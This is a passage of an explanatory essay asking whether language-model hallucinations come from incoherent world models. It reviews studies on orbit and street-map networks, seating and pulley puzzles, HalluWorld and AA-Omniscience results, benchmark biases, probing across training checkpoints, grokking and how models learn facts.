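In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues at Stanford (2026) blame how the planetary data was encoded. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token, so nothing in the input showed that interval 3,000 lies next to interval 3,001. Liu's group found that a linear probe could recover coordinates from the trained network's token representations with an R² of only 0.86, too rough for calculating distances.

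They built a simpler version of the task with one planet and one time scale. Their transformer received coordinates as ordinary numbers, with small random errors added in training so that it would learn to recover from its own mistakes. When its input was limited to the last two positions, probes read the force from its activations with an R² of about 0.999. With 100 positions, R² was about 0.9, but probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly. With the longer input, the network had apparently learned to predict the orbit by fitting an ellipse, as Kepler did, instead of calculating the force, as Newton did.

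This reply shows that the failure depends on how researchers set up the training and is not built into transformers. The evidence for a Newtonian model is weaker than the R² suggests. For short time steps, the force follows almost directly from three successive positions, so a network that predicts the next position from the last two has nearly computed the force already. Liu and colleagues also did not intervene on the forces to see whether the predictions changed. The network that fitted ellipses had a lower error than the one credited with the more fundamental Newtonian model.

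Another proposal is multi-token prediction, which trains the network to predict several future tokens at once instead of only the next. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analyse a simplified version of this process mathematically in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*. They conclude that it pulls together the activations for different histories that lead to the same future, which should improve compression.

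Their experiments on street networks with 100 junctions support this. They compared the activations for routes that had the same destination and the same next position. The average cosine similarity was 0.22 for a model trained on one token at a time and 0.32 for one trained on four. It would be 1 for a model that represented such routes identically.

But this training can also create false connections. Suppose that the data contain only the routes A–C–E and B–D–E. Both C and D lead to E, so when a small model learned to predict E two steps ahead, it also strengthened the step from A to D, which never occurs in the data. Zhong and colleagues call such illegal shortcuts structural hallucinations. Their remedy adds two penalties to the loss:

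total loss = prediction loss + 0.1 × path penalty + 0.1 × token penalty

The path penalty keeps the network's forecast of its later activations close to the activations it then produces. The token penalty keeps the forecast close to the representation of the correct token. With both penalties, the similarity rose to 0.38, and the team reports more valid routes and greater robustness, including on the Manhattan taxi data. These networks learned only to navigate, so it is still unclear whether the method would make a general language model more truthful.

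### Seats and pulleys

The taxi and orbit networks are far smaller than the models behind chatbots and were never trained on ordinary text, so Vafa and colleagues also tested eight language models, including GPT-4, on puzzles about three people in three seats. A state is the set of seating arrangements that the clues still allow. Two lists of clues that leave the same arrangements open should allow the same further statements, even if the lists are worded differently.

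GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues fixed the whole arrangement, but it scored only 21% on compression and 56% on distinction recall. The best compression score in the study's table was 53%, for the 110-billion-weight version of Qwen 1.5. Each compression check involved five further statements, and one disagreement counted as failure. If GPT-4's disagreements were independent, its score would be consistent with treating about 73% of individual statements alike, which is still poor for a model that solved every fully specified puzzle.

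Cognitive scientists have long used pulleys to study how people imagine machines. In *LLM world models are mental*, Robertson and Wolff (2025) adapted these tests for three versions of GPT-4 and for Claude 3 Opus, all released in 2023 or 2024. The models received drawings of pulley systems as computer code and had to estimate each system's mechanical advantage, the factor by which it reduces the force needed to lift a weight. With a mechanical advantage of 4, for example, a person needs only a quarter of the force.

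The correct answers ranged from 1 to 5, so guessing among them would be right 20% of the time. The models were right between 23.1% and 26.1% of the time. Their estimates tended to rise with the correct answer, mainly because the models seem to have counted pulleys. More pulleys often mean a greater mechanical advantage, but some only redirect the rope and add none. The models mostly ignored irrelevant details such as the height of the ceiling.

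In a second test, the models compared a working system with a jumble of the same parts and picked the working one fairly reliably, with an F1 score of 0.8 (F1 combines precision and recall, and its maximum is 1). In a third test, the parts of the nonworking system were connected but transferred no force to the weight, and the score dropped to 0.46, which Robertson and Wolff interpret as guessing. The models apparently represented which parts were present and roughly how they were arranged, but not how the arrangement transmits force.

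### Errors measured against a known world

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *HalluWorld*, tested newer models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. They built three kinds of environment in which a program always knows the true state:

- grid worlds with rooms, fires, floods and doors, with 839 questions;
- chess positions, with 350 questions;
- records of work on a Linux computer, with 529 questions.

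An answer counts as a hallucination if it is false in the environment. The questions cover direct observation, memory, the effects of actions, inferences from several pieces of evidence and, except in chess, facts the model cannot determine.

The best models made few errors on questions about what they could observe. In the grid worlds, GPT-5.5 had an error rate of 0.4% on these questions but 25.3% on questions about causes and consequences. GPT-4o's error rate doubled from 6.8% to 13.6% when it received the layout as a drawing made of text characters instead of a list of objects. A system with one coherent model of a room should give the same answers in both cases, unless it misreads the drawing.

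Letting the models reason at length before they answered removed some of these errors but not others.

| Questions | Model | Error rate without extended reasoning | Error rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, all | GPT-5.5 | 48.3% | 0.3% |
| Chess, all | Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 24.7% |
| Chess, memory | Claude Opus 4.6 | 29.2% | 2.1% |
| Chess, consequences of moves | Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.0% | 48.0% |
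| Grid worlds, causes and consequences | Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.1% | 25.2% |
| Grid worlds, causes and consequences | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.7% | 24.0% |

GPT-5.5's chess results with and without extended reasoning show how much an error rate can change while the trained model stays the same. The comparison favors reasoning, because by default models could use 16,000 tokens for thinking but only 256 for an answer, which left them little room to work anything out without extended reasoning.

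The errors that remained with extended reasoning mostly concern what will happen next and what cannot be determined from the evidence. In the Linux tasks, GPT-5.5 with extended reasoning had an error rate of 5.9% overall, but 23.1% on the questions that test whether a model admits it cannot tell. At several of the longer reasoning settings, it did worse on these questions than with no extended reasoning. Liu and colleagues suggest that in the grid worlds, longer reasoning gives a model more opportunities to make up intermediate events, but they did not test this explanation directly.

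Written statements also misled the models. In one grid world, Claude Opus 4.6 got 28.4% of answers wrong without a notice board and 42.0% with one, even though the notice was accurate.

Liu and colleagues conclude that hallucination is fundamentally a failure of world modelling, but this follows from the definition they adopt. The benchmark is useful for the dispute because it separates kinds of error that a single score would combine.

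### Marcus's explanation of hallucinations

Marcus argues that language models hallucinate because they lack proper world models. He defines a world model as a persistent, stable representation of a set of things that the system can update as those things change. A conventional chess program has one because it stores the position and updates it after every move. He accepts that a world model may be incomplete but thinks it must be trustworthy.

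Chess is his main example. Openings are so common in the training text that a language model can continue them without representing the board. Later positions are mostly new, and illegal moves appear there. ChatGPT correctly explained to him that a queen cannot jump over a knight, but it tried to make that move in a game that a reader sent him. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher told him that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, also played illegal moves, in one case after only four moves and in another after six.

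Marcus explains factual errors in the same way. ChatGPT called the comedian Harry Shearer British, although Wikipedia and many other sources say he was born in Los Angeles. In Marcus's view, the system reconstructs its answer from fragments of text, whereas a database would store the birthplace. He makes the same point about a newspaper's summer reading list that attributed made-up books to real authors.

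Playing legal chess requires a model of where the pieces are and how they move. Shearer's birthplace, like a stranger's birthday, is a single fact that a system has to store or look up. A library catalogue would be enough to catch the invented books. Reliable records could therefore prevent these factual errors even if the system's world models were no better.

More recent results also count against his claim that language models cannot keep track of a chess board. In HalluWorld, o3 had an error rate of 2.0% on questions about chess positions and 2.1% on those that required it to keep track of a game without seeing the board. GPT-5.5 with extended reasoning made no errors on these memory questions or on questions about legal moves. Answering questions is easier than playing a whole game, so these results do not prove that the models would never make an illegal move.

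### How far the evidence answers the objections

Defenders of world models can reply that small networks trained from scratch on routes or orbits may not be representative of large language models. A language model learns from text about many subjects, and what it learns about one may help with another. Researchers have only partly tested this reply. The seating puzzles revealed similar incoherence in much larger models, but those models date from 2024 or earlier. HalluWorld covers newer models and finds weaknesses in forecasting consequences, but it does not measure compression or distinction. Newer models might do much better on the seating puzzles, particularly with extended reasoning.

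Another reply is that a few impossible streets should not disqualify a network, because people's mental maps are not fully coherent either. Neither of Vafa's studies gave people the same tests, so there is no human score to compare with the networks' 5% to 50% on compression. The detours suggest a practical difference between people and the networks, since a driver who takes a wrong turn can normally still find the way home. But a driver can also look at the street signs, while the taxi networks had to work out their position from the list of turns.

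The reply best supported by experiments is that a partial map can still reduce errors. The random-walk network failed half of the compression checks, yet nearly all its routes remained valid when one turn in ten was a detour. Networks with lower compression scores almost always failed under the same conditions. This is the result one would expect if the better map were responsible, but the comparison does not prove it because the networks also differed in their training data.

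The same experiment also limits how much error an incoherent map can explain. Without detours, the shortest-path network gave valid directions 99% of the time, as often as the random-walk network, which had a much better map. Replacing the shortest-path network with the random-walk network would have greatly reduced the error rate on trips with detours but left it unchanged on ordinary trips.

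## Have error rates fallen, and what would an explanation have to show

Newer language models generally give fewer wrong answers than older ones on the same factual tests, though some do worse than their predecessors. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports that AI tools "might be hallucinating less", but that polished, confident language makes the remaining errors harder to notice. Dan Klein, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Axios that developers optimise these systems for speed, helpfulness and user satisfaction, which are not the same as truth. The article gives no error rates, so evidence that they have fallen has to come from repeated tests.

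### Results on repeated tests

One such test is AA-Omniscience, which Jackson and colleagues developed at the testing company Artificial Analysis. Its first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health, business and software. The team used a program based on GPT-5 to write questions from authoritative sources, and kept those that were unambiguous and hard enough for the leading models of 2025. One question asks which Arkansas county contained the 79-acre farm at issue in a 1963 court case. The models have no access to search, and their instructions say that it is better to admit ignorance than to give a wrong answer. The main result is a net score:

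net score = 100 × (correct answers − wrong answers) / all questions

In November 2025, GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly. Its hallucination rate, which on this test is the share of wrong answers among all questions not answered fully correctly, was 81%, so it answered 49% of all questions wrongly (81% of the remaining 61%). By late April 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 with 57% correct, and the newsletter karozieminski gives its hallucination rate as 86%. If both figures come from the same setting, GPT-5.5 answered about 37% of all questions wrongly, 12 percentage points fewer than GPT-5. The error rate fell even though the hallucination rate rose by five points, because GPT-5.5 answered more questions correctly, which outweighed its greater tendency to guess on the rest.

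OpenAI also counts errors in answers to prompts like those people send to ChatGPT. Creative Collaboration's *OpenAI says GPT-5 hallucinates less* (2025) reports OpenAI's figures for GPT-4o and GPT-5, and Aigazine reports those for three later "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer.

| Test | Models, with date of the latest | Error rates | Denominator | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
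| AA-Omniscience, first version | GPT-5, GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 49%, 37% | All questions | Off |
| ChatGPT prompts | GPT-4o, GPT-5 (August 2025) | 12.9%, 9.6% | Claims | Unclear |
| ChatGPT prompts | GPT-5, 5.1 and 5.2 Thinking (December 2025) | 1.1%, 1.5%, 0.8% | Claims | Unclear |
| The same prompts, major errors only | GPT-5, 5.1 and 5.2 Thinking (December 2025) | 7.3%, 8.8%, 5.8% | Responses | Unclear |

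Only figures in the same row can be meaningfully compared. GPT-5 appears with both 9.6% and 1.1%, but these figures are for different versions of the system and come from separate reports. Error rates did not fall steadily, since GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 in both rows for the Thinking models.

The newest models continue the trend. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of difficult conversations. Anthropic says Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinates markedly less than Sonnet 4.6. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model had the lowest error rate of the models compared on ECLeKTic, a test of factual questions in several languages. It got 12.1% of the questions wrong and answered "Unsure" to 55.2%, so it kept its error rate low partly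 by declining to answer.

A revised version of AA-Omniscience appeared in October 2026. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%. Its net score of 46 implies that it got 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, with a hallucination rate of 11%. If c is the percentage it got right and w the percentage it got wrong, then

c − w = 54 and w = 0.11 × (100 − c)

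which gives about 59% right and 5% wrong. The best model of November 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, had 36% right and 31% wrong on the first version. Most models score lower on the revised version, so easier questions are unlikely to explain the improvement.

### The rise in errors in 2025

In spring 2025, OpenAI's new reasoning models o3 and o4-mini made more errors than the older o1 on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures. Newser's *A Big Problem for AI* (2025), which summarises a New York Times report, gives o3's hallucination rate as 33%, and o4-mini's was higher. The Star's *AI is getting more powerful, but its hallucinations are getting worse* (2025) describes the same pattern in reasoning systems from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, which had improved at mathematics but become less reliable on facts. On one test, the hallucination rates of newer systems reached 79%.

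One explanation, which a defender of the technology gave in Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025), is that o3 makes more errors because it takes "more swings at the plate". The error rate is a product of two quantities:

error rate = share of questions attempted × share of attempts that are wrong

Suppose an old model attempts 60 of 100 questions and a new one attempts 90, and that 40% of each model's attempts are wrong. The old model gives 36 right answers and 24 wrong ones, and the new model gives 54 right and 36 wrong. As shares of all 100 questions, accuracy has risen by 18 points and the error rate by 12, although the new model is no more reliable when it answers.

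Attempting more questions can't fully explain the results of every reasoning model. If a model keeps its existing answers and only adds new ones, its number of right answers can't fall. But the reasoning model that Ettinger's team compared with an earlier Olmo model scored lower on PopQA, the test of factual recall, while scoring much higher in mathematics. It must have failed some PopQA questions that the earlier model got right.

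It is hard to tell whether later OpenAI models reversed the rise on PersonQA. The Day After AI's *ChatGPT 5.1 vs Rivals* reports that OpenAI published no PersonQA results for GPT-5 or GPT-5.1. On SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions, GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors than o4-mini, but mainly because it declined to answer more often. The results on ChatGPT prompts suggest that errors were falling again by the end of 2025, although they rose with GPT-5.1.

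Exceptions have continued in 2026. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes Claude Opus 5 as more prone to hallucination than the earlier Claude Fable 5. Artificial Analysis listed Opus 5 at 61% accuracy and Fable 5 at 65% on the first version of AA-Omniscience. Fable 5 is also more expensive, so a newer model is not always more capable.

General ability is also a poor guide to error rates. Jackson and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, had a better net score than some newer models that beat it on most other tests. Among models with public weights, larger ones usually gave more correct answers but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates.

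### Why the trend depends on the test

Some differences between tests come from how testers choose the questions. OpenAI's comparison of Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol uses conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. Suppose that two equally good models each make errors in 10% of conversations, and that their errors are unrelated. If testers collect the conversations that the old model got wrong and rerun both models on them, the old model may repeat most of its errors, while the new one gets only about 10% wrong. The new model will then look far better even though it isn't. This bias affects OpenAI's comparison to the extent that Sol shares the errors of the earlier models. OpenAI warns that error rates on these conversations are much higher than in ordinary use.

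The first version of AA-Omniscience has a similar bias, because the team used models available at the time to filter its questions for difficulty. Some of those models may have been unlucky on the questions that stayed in the set. Later models did not affect the selection, so they have a slight advantage.

Testers also revise their tests, so scores from different versions may not be comparable. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* reports that the revised AA-Omniscience has 3,000 questions, down from 6,000. The company removed questions that had become too easy, corrected faulty ones and added new ones, and it advises against comparing scores directly across the two versions. Anthropic also made its test of false premises harder, so Mythos Preview's honesty rate of 80.0% can be compared with Opus 4.6's 76.0% on the same version, but not with figures in earlier system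 cards.

A test can also stop measuring improvement. OpenAI considers HealthBench, its set of graded health conversations, to be near the point where the remaining differences are mostly noise. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both score 95.5 on one part of it, but on the newer version for clinicians, Astra scores 64.7 and Sol 60.5. Faulty questions, such as those in SimpleQA, have a similar effect, because even a system whose answers are all true may be marked wrong on some of them.

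Contamination occurs when test questions and their answers end up in the training text, and it inflates scores because a model can recall the answers. Jackson's team published 600 of the original questions, and Artificial Analysis left these out of the revised version. When the revised version came out, 86 models scored on average 0.2 points lower on its public questions than on its private ones. This gives a baseline for future models. If they do much better on the public questions than on the private ones, contamination will be the likely reason. The baseline doesn't show that the 86 models' training was free of contamination, because the new public questions had only just appeared.

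Learning a fact from an ordinary source does not count as contamination, and newer models have more recent sources to learn from. This gives them little advantage on the first version of AA-Omniscience, where fewer than 2% of the questions are about information that first became available in 2025.

Grading mistakes matter most when error rates are low. Artificial Analysis changed its grading model from Gemini 2.5 Flash to GPT-5.6 Luna between the two versions, and OpenAI used a grading model with web access for the ChatGPT prompts. A grader that wrongly rejected one true claim in 200 would add about 0.5 percentage points to every error rate. That would matter little for a rate of 37%, but it would account for more than half of GPT-5.2's 0.8%.

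When a model's answers get longer, the share of responses containing an error can rise even as the error rate per claim falls. Suppose errors are independent. If an old model makes five claims per response, each with a 1.5% chance of being wrong, about 7% of its responses will contain an error. If a new model makes twelve claims per response, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, about 11% will.

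A very low error rate may reveal little about how many questions a model can answer correctly. MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion weights, had the lowest hallucination rate on the first version of AA-Omniscience, at 1%. It must have declined nearly every question it could not answer. Under the test's scoring, a model that declined every question would have ranked fourth out of 36 in November 2025.

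### Four tests of the world-model explanation

Better world models are one possible cause of the fall. Others are more stored facts, more abstention, web access and longer reasoning. To support the world-model explanation, researchers would have to show four things:

- the map improves as errors fall;
- errors fall most where the map has improved most;
- changing the map changes the errors;
- the fall remains when search, abstention and reasoning time are held fixed.

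"Map" here stands for any domain model, including one of family relations or chess.

A more coherent map can explain a fall in errors only if the map improved before or during the fall. Researchers could track the map separately from the errors with the compression test, which checks whether a model treats two routes to the same place alike. Suppose a developer saves five versions of a model during training, and their error rates on questions about a city's streets are 40%, 35%, 28%, 22% and 20%. If the compression score stays at 10% throughout, or rises only after the error rate has reached 20%, a more coherent map did not cause the fall.

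Even if world models improved in step with falling error rates, this would be weak evidence that they caused the fall, because almost everything about language models improves from one generation to the next. Their poetry improves, for example, but that wouldn't explain why they make fewer factual errors.

Comparing how much errors fall in different subjects, within the same pair of models, avoids much of this problem. In the invented example below, the new model has a much better map of a city than the old one, but its model of family relations is unchanged. Questions about strangers' birthdays serve as a control because no map could help answer them.

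| Questions about | Map score, old and new | Errors, old model | Errors, new model, if maps explain the fall | Errors, new model, if something else does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City streets | 20%, 60% | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| Family relations | 50%, 50% | 40% | 40% | 30% |
| Strangers' birthdays | None possible | 40% | 40% | 30% |

If error rates fell equally in all three subjects, that would count against the world-model explanation, because it would suggest a general cause, such as models declining more questions.

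This test also limits how much the AA-Omniscience results can support the explanation. Many of its questions ask for a single detail, such as the county in the Arkansas case or the version of a software library that introduced a feature. A coherent model of the law does not include the location of a particular farm. The link between size and accuracy fits better with the DeepSeek developers' view that larger models store more facts. AA-Omniscience provides some of the clearest evidence that error rates have fallen, but it mostly contains questions on which better world models should help least.

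**Changing the map.** If the map matters, researchers should be able to raise the error rate by damaging it. In the Othello experiments, changing one square on the network's internal board changed the moves that depended on that square. To explain a difference between two models, however, researchers would have to make the new model's map about as poor as the old one's and see how much of the old error rate returns:

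share of the fall explained = (errors with the worsened map − errors of the new model) / (errors of the old model − errors of the new model)

Suppose the old model gets 40% of the street questions wrong and the new one 20%. The map accounts for 75% of the fall if the new model gets 35% wrong with the worsened map, but only 10% if it gets 22% wrong. The researchers would also have to damage an unrelated part of the activations to the same degree. If this also raised the error rate to 35%, the experiment would show only that damaged models make more errors.

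Suppose the old system gets 40% of questions wrong in ordinary use and the new one gets 20% wrong. To hold other causes fixed, testers then switch off search for both, require an answer to every question and allow both the same number of reasoning tokens. If the error rates are now 40% and 39%, the new model's map can directly explain at most one point of the original 20-point difference. It might still have helped indirectly. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model needs some knowledge of a subject to search well, for instance to recognise what an acronym in the question stands for.

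The comparison between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 on AA-Omniscience meets part of this requirement. Neither model had access to search, and a change in abstention can't explain the whole improvement. GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions fully correctly and 49% wrongly, so it declined or only partly answered the remaining 12%. Even if it had answered all of those correctly, it would have reached only 51%. GPT-5.5 reached 57%, so it must have correctly answered at least 6% of the test that GPT-5 got wrong.

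GPT-5 ran at the "high" reasoning setting and GPT-5.5 at "xhigh", so the comparison did not hold reasoning time fixed. In OpenAI's results, Astra's advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol was particularly large at the lowest reasoning settings, so longer reasoning is unlikely to be the main cause of that improvement. But the improvement could have come from storing more facts just as easily as from a better world model.

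## Longer training, better maps and fewer errors

To tell better maps from more stored facts, researchers can follow one model through training instead of comparing two finished systems. They save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training and measure each copy's errors and internal structure.

### What "longer training" can mean

People use the phrase "longer training" for four different changes. Take a network that learns to find routes in the nine-junction town:

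- new routes can include streets that were missing from its map;
- repeats of old routes add no streets, but they give training more time to turn stored routes into a map;
- a larger network has room for more stored routes, whether or not it has a map;
- post-training can teach the network to use the map it has, or to decline when it is lost.

A newer chatbot often differs from an older one in its size, its post-training, and the number of new and repeated examples it was trained on. Only the new and repeated examples increase the training length. Checkpoints from a single pretraining run have the same size and no post-training, so comparing them shows the effect of additional training alone.

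### Programs for a robot

Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, followed a transformer with 350 million weights as it learned to write programs for a simulated robot on an eight-by-eight grid with obstacles. The robot can step forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker or pick one up. Each of the 500,000 training examples showed five grids before a program ran, the same five grids afterwards, and then the program, a list of six to ten commands. No example showed a grid partway through a program.

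The network then wrote programs for new sets of grids. During the first half of training, its programs were repetitive and only about 10% were correct. That share rose to 25% three-quarters of the way through training and to 92.4% by the end.

At regular intervals, Jin and Rinard trained probes on the activations after each command to predict the robot's position relative to its start, the direction it faced, and whether an obstacle blocked its way. Over the second half of training, probe accuracy and the share of correct programs rose together, with an R² between 0.82 and 0.90 depending on the type of probe.

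As with Othello, the probes might have computed the positions themselves, here by carrying out a stored list of commands. To test this, Jin and Rinard devised an "interventional baseline" that kept the programs and the activations but changed what the commands mean. In one version, "turn left" and "turn right" swap meanings. In another, every command gets a new meaning, so that "turn right", for example, makes the robot step forward. They reran the programs under the new meanings and trained new probes to read the new positions from the old activations. A probe that merely interprets a list of commands should learn the new meanings as easily as the real ones.

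| Probe | Real meanings | Left and right swapped | All commands changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| Nonlinear, one extra layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Nonlinear, two extra layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Every probe did worse with the new meanings, so the activations fit the real meanings better than they would if they recorded only a list of commands. These drops are the evidence, not the score of 82.3%, since the most powerful probe still reached 76.1% when every command had a new meaning. The comparison also showed that the probes' apparent success early in training was misleading. They did equally well with left and right swapped, because the network was writing so few different programs that a probe could easily learn them all.

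The interventional baseline tests what the network represents, but not whether the network uses that representation to write programs, because despite its name it does not alter the network's activations. In Jin and Rinard's results, the map improves as errors fall, as the explanation requires, but that alone is weak evidence that the better map causes the fall in errors. The network was also trained only on very simple programs, with no loops or conditions.

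### Right inside, wrong outside

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, made similar measurements on Pythia, a family of language models trained on ordinary text, with public checkpoints. Each question assigned a one-word task to each of six items, continued with distracting words, and then asked for one item's task. They used a probe to try to read the right task from the model's activations. The table shows the results for the model with 1.4 billion weights.

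| Training step | Wrong answers out of 400 | Wrong answers for which the probe was right |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 330 | 75 |
| 8,000 | 321 | 74 |
| 32,000 | 306 | 156 |
| 143,000 | 272 | 225 |

The model's error rate fell from 83% to 68%, while the share of its errors for which the probe had the right answer rose from 23% to 83%. Most of the improvement in the representation therefore did not make the model's answers more accurate.

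Ravulapalli and Chadha also pushed the activations towards the probe's answer whenever it differed from the model's. At the last checkpoint, this raised accuracy from 32% to 75%. At step 8,000, it lowered accuracy slightly. Pushing towards the known correct answer already repaired 239 of 298 errors at that step, so the model could respond to a good correction, but the probe's answers were not yet reliable enough to provide one consistently.

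These results fit Laubrock's finding that base models can represent whether a statement is true without using that information in their answers. A better world model may do little to reduce the error rate until something else, such as post-training, makes the model use it. The figures are limited because Ravulapalli and Chadha chose the layer for the probe separately at each checkpoint and did not track individual questions from one checkpoint to the next. They also make no claim about what caused the errors.

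Longer training improved this representation only in models with at least a billion weights. Probe accuracy rose clearly during training in the three larger Pythia models that the researchers could use. In the models with 160 and 410 million weights, it ended at or barely above the one in six expected from guessing among the listed tasks.

A flat probe score is also poor evidence that a map has stopped improving. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) reports that once a probe scores close to the maximum, its score no longer reflects changes in the representation, and that many such changes happen later in pretraining.

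### From stored answers to a rule

The clearest example of longer training producing a better map is grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later starts to answer new questions correctly. Alethea Power and colleagues described it in 2022 in small networks that learned arithmetic.

The usual example is modular addition, which works like a clock. On a twelve-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. There are 144 such sums, counting 9 + 5 and 5 + 9 separately. Suppose a network trains on 50 of them over and over. It can store those 50 answers and make no errors on them, but get only about one in twelve of the other 94 right, which is no better than guessing. In experiments with clocks of about a hundred numbers, networks stayed in this state for a long time and then, with no new examples, began to get the remaining sums right.

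Nanda and other colleagues took such a network apart in 2023 and found that it had learned to treat numbers as angles. On the twelve-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is 270 degrees and 5 is 150. Together they make 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle and combines them with a formula from school trigonometry:

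cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B

The network then gives each possible answer a score of cos(A + B − C), where C is the answer's angle. The right answer scores 1, and its neighbours on the twelve-hour clock score 0.87. The network adds the scores from several versions of the clock that turn at different speeds to make the right answer stand out more.

The stored answers and the rotation both give the right results on the training sums, so the prediction loss alone does not favour either. But training often adds a penalty for large weights, which favours the rotation because it needs smaller ones. Nanda's team found that the rotation developed gradually while the network was still getting new sums wrong, and that the errors fell quickly once the network discarded its memorised answers. The map therefore improved before the errors fell, as it must if the world-model explanation is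 right. Neither new data nor a larger network can account for the change.

Grokking does not always happen. *Too Big to Think* (2025) describes a transformer with about 10 million weights that trained on addition and subtraction for 1.5 million steps. It reached about 98% accuracy on problems like those in its training set but stayed at 0% on a type of problem the researchers had left out of training.

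Large language models also learn under different conditions, since they are trained on most of their text only once or a few times. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) looks for the effect in ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a public language model. It counts a training passage as memorised once the loss on it is low and stable, and compares memorisation with the model's results on tests of mathematics, code, common sense and specialist subjects. The analysis concentrates on test questions that the model came to answer correctly and consistently before pretraining ended, so it can show when an ability appeared but leaves out the questions on which longer training never helped. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) looks instead for delayed learning of grammar, using pairs of nearly identical sentences in which only one is grammatical.

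Grammar and arithmetic have rules that a model can discover by training for longer. A list of strangers' birthdays has none.

### How a network learns who was born where

Models learn arbitrary facts mostly through repetition in the training data. Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues found in 2023 that a language model is more likely to answer a factual question correctly when its training data contains more documents relevant to the question. Larger models did better on rare facts.

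Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied the process in *How do language models learn facts?*, using a transformer with 44 million weights trained on invented biographies. Each person had a birth date, a birthplace, a university, a subject of study, an employer and a home city. None of these facts followed from the others, so no map could help the network learn them. The team tested the network on each person with sentence patterns it had not seen used for that person, so remembering whole sentences was not enough.

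The network first learned how common each answer was, for instance what share of people came from Shanghai. Its loss then stayed flat for a long stretch, at the lowest level possible using only these frequencies and no information about any individual. It started to link people to their facts only after this plateau. The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people.

During the plateau, the network was learning to look facts up by using attention to carry information from a person's name to the place where the answer belonged. Zucchet's team showed this by restarting the training with attention patterns copied from a later checkpoint, which eliminated the plateau. This general structure reduced the network's errors on every person in the data, but it was a way to retrieve facts and not a model of the world, so better internal structure can lower the error rate without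 a better world model.

The same network started to hallucinate just as it began to learn facts about individuals. Before that, when asked for the birthplace of someone outside its training data, it had correctly spread its probabilities across many cities. Afterwards, it gave confident wrong answers about such people, though with less confidence than for people in the data. Longer training made it more accurate about people in the data and more overconfident about everyone else. The effect on the overall error rate would depend on how many questions are about people outside the data and whether the system can decline to answer them.

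The mix of data affected how much the network learned. When some people appeared more often than others, the plateau was shorter, but the network took longer to learn about the rare ones. Starting with a small group and adding everyone else later worked better than either an even or an uneven mix. In this case, repeating some facts in new words early on helped the network learn more facts overall. Repeating too few people too often led it to overfit, learning the particular examples at the expense of general patterns.

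### When more training makes the finished system worse

Zucchet and colleagues also tried to teach the network about new people after the original training. Within a few hundred steps, it lost much of what it had learned about the original people and learned very little about the new ones. Mixing old biographies into the new data reduced the damage but did not prevent the initial drop. Further training restored some of the lost facts and eventually added new ones. Zucchet and colleagues trace the damage to the part of the network that stores the facts, because the attention patterns hardly changed.

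*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that extended pretraining made models of several sizes and designs harder to fine-tune, an effect it calls catastrophic overtraining. Its mathematical analysis predicts the worst results when the new task differs greatly from pretraining. The effect also appears when researchers slightly disturb the weights, so longer pretraining seems to make the models more fragile in general. A longer run could therefore produce a better base model but a worse chatbot. The paper leaves open which features of pretraining make the effect severe.

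### Why base models get birthdays wrong

Kalai and colleagues derive the link between birthdays that appear only once in the training data and a base model's errors in several steps. They start from the observation that a system must in some sense be able to tell true statements from false ones if it produces true ones.

Imagine a list of statements about birthdays. Half come from the training text, which the proof assumes to be free of errors, and the other half are false statements picked at random. Any language model can sort this list. It marks a statement as true if it gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible wrong answers, and as false otherwise. For birthdays, E is 364. Kalai and colleagues prove that

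error rate ≥ 2 × share sorted wrongly − V/E − δ

where V is the number of acceptable answers. Here V is 2, the right date and "I don't know", so V/E is about 0.5%.

For example, a model with no information about a stranger's birthday gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model marks every statement as false. It therefore misclassifies the true statements, which make up 50% of the list, and the formula gives an error rate of at least 99.5%. The actual rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

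The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it marks as true and their share of the text. Pretraining keeps δ small because, if this total were too high or too low, the model could lower its loss by scaling those probabilities down or up. This is also why a base model doesn't answer "I don't know" every time. A model that did would make no errors, but texts about birthdays contain dates, so its δ would be large and its loss high.

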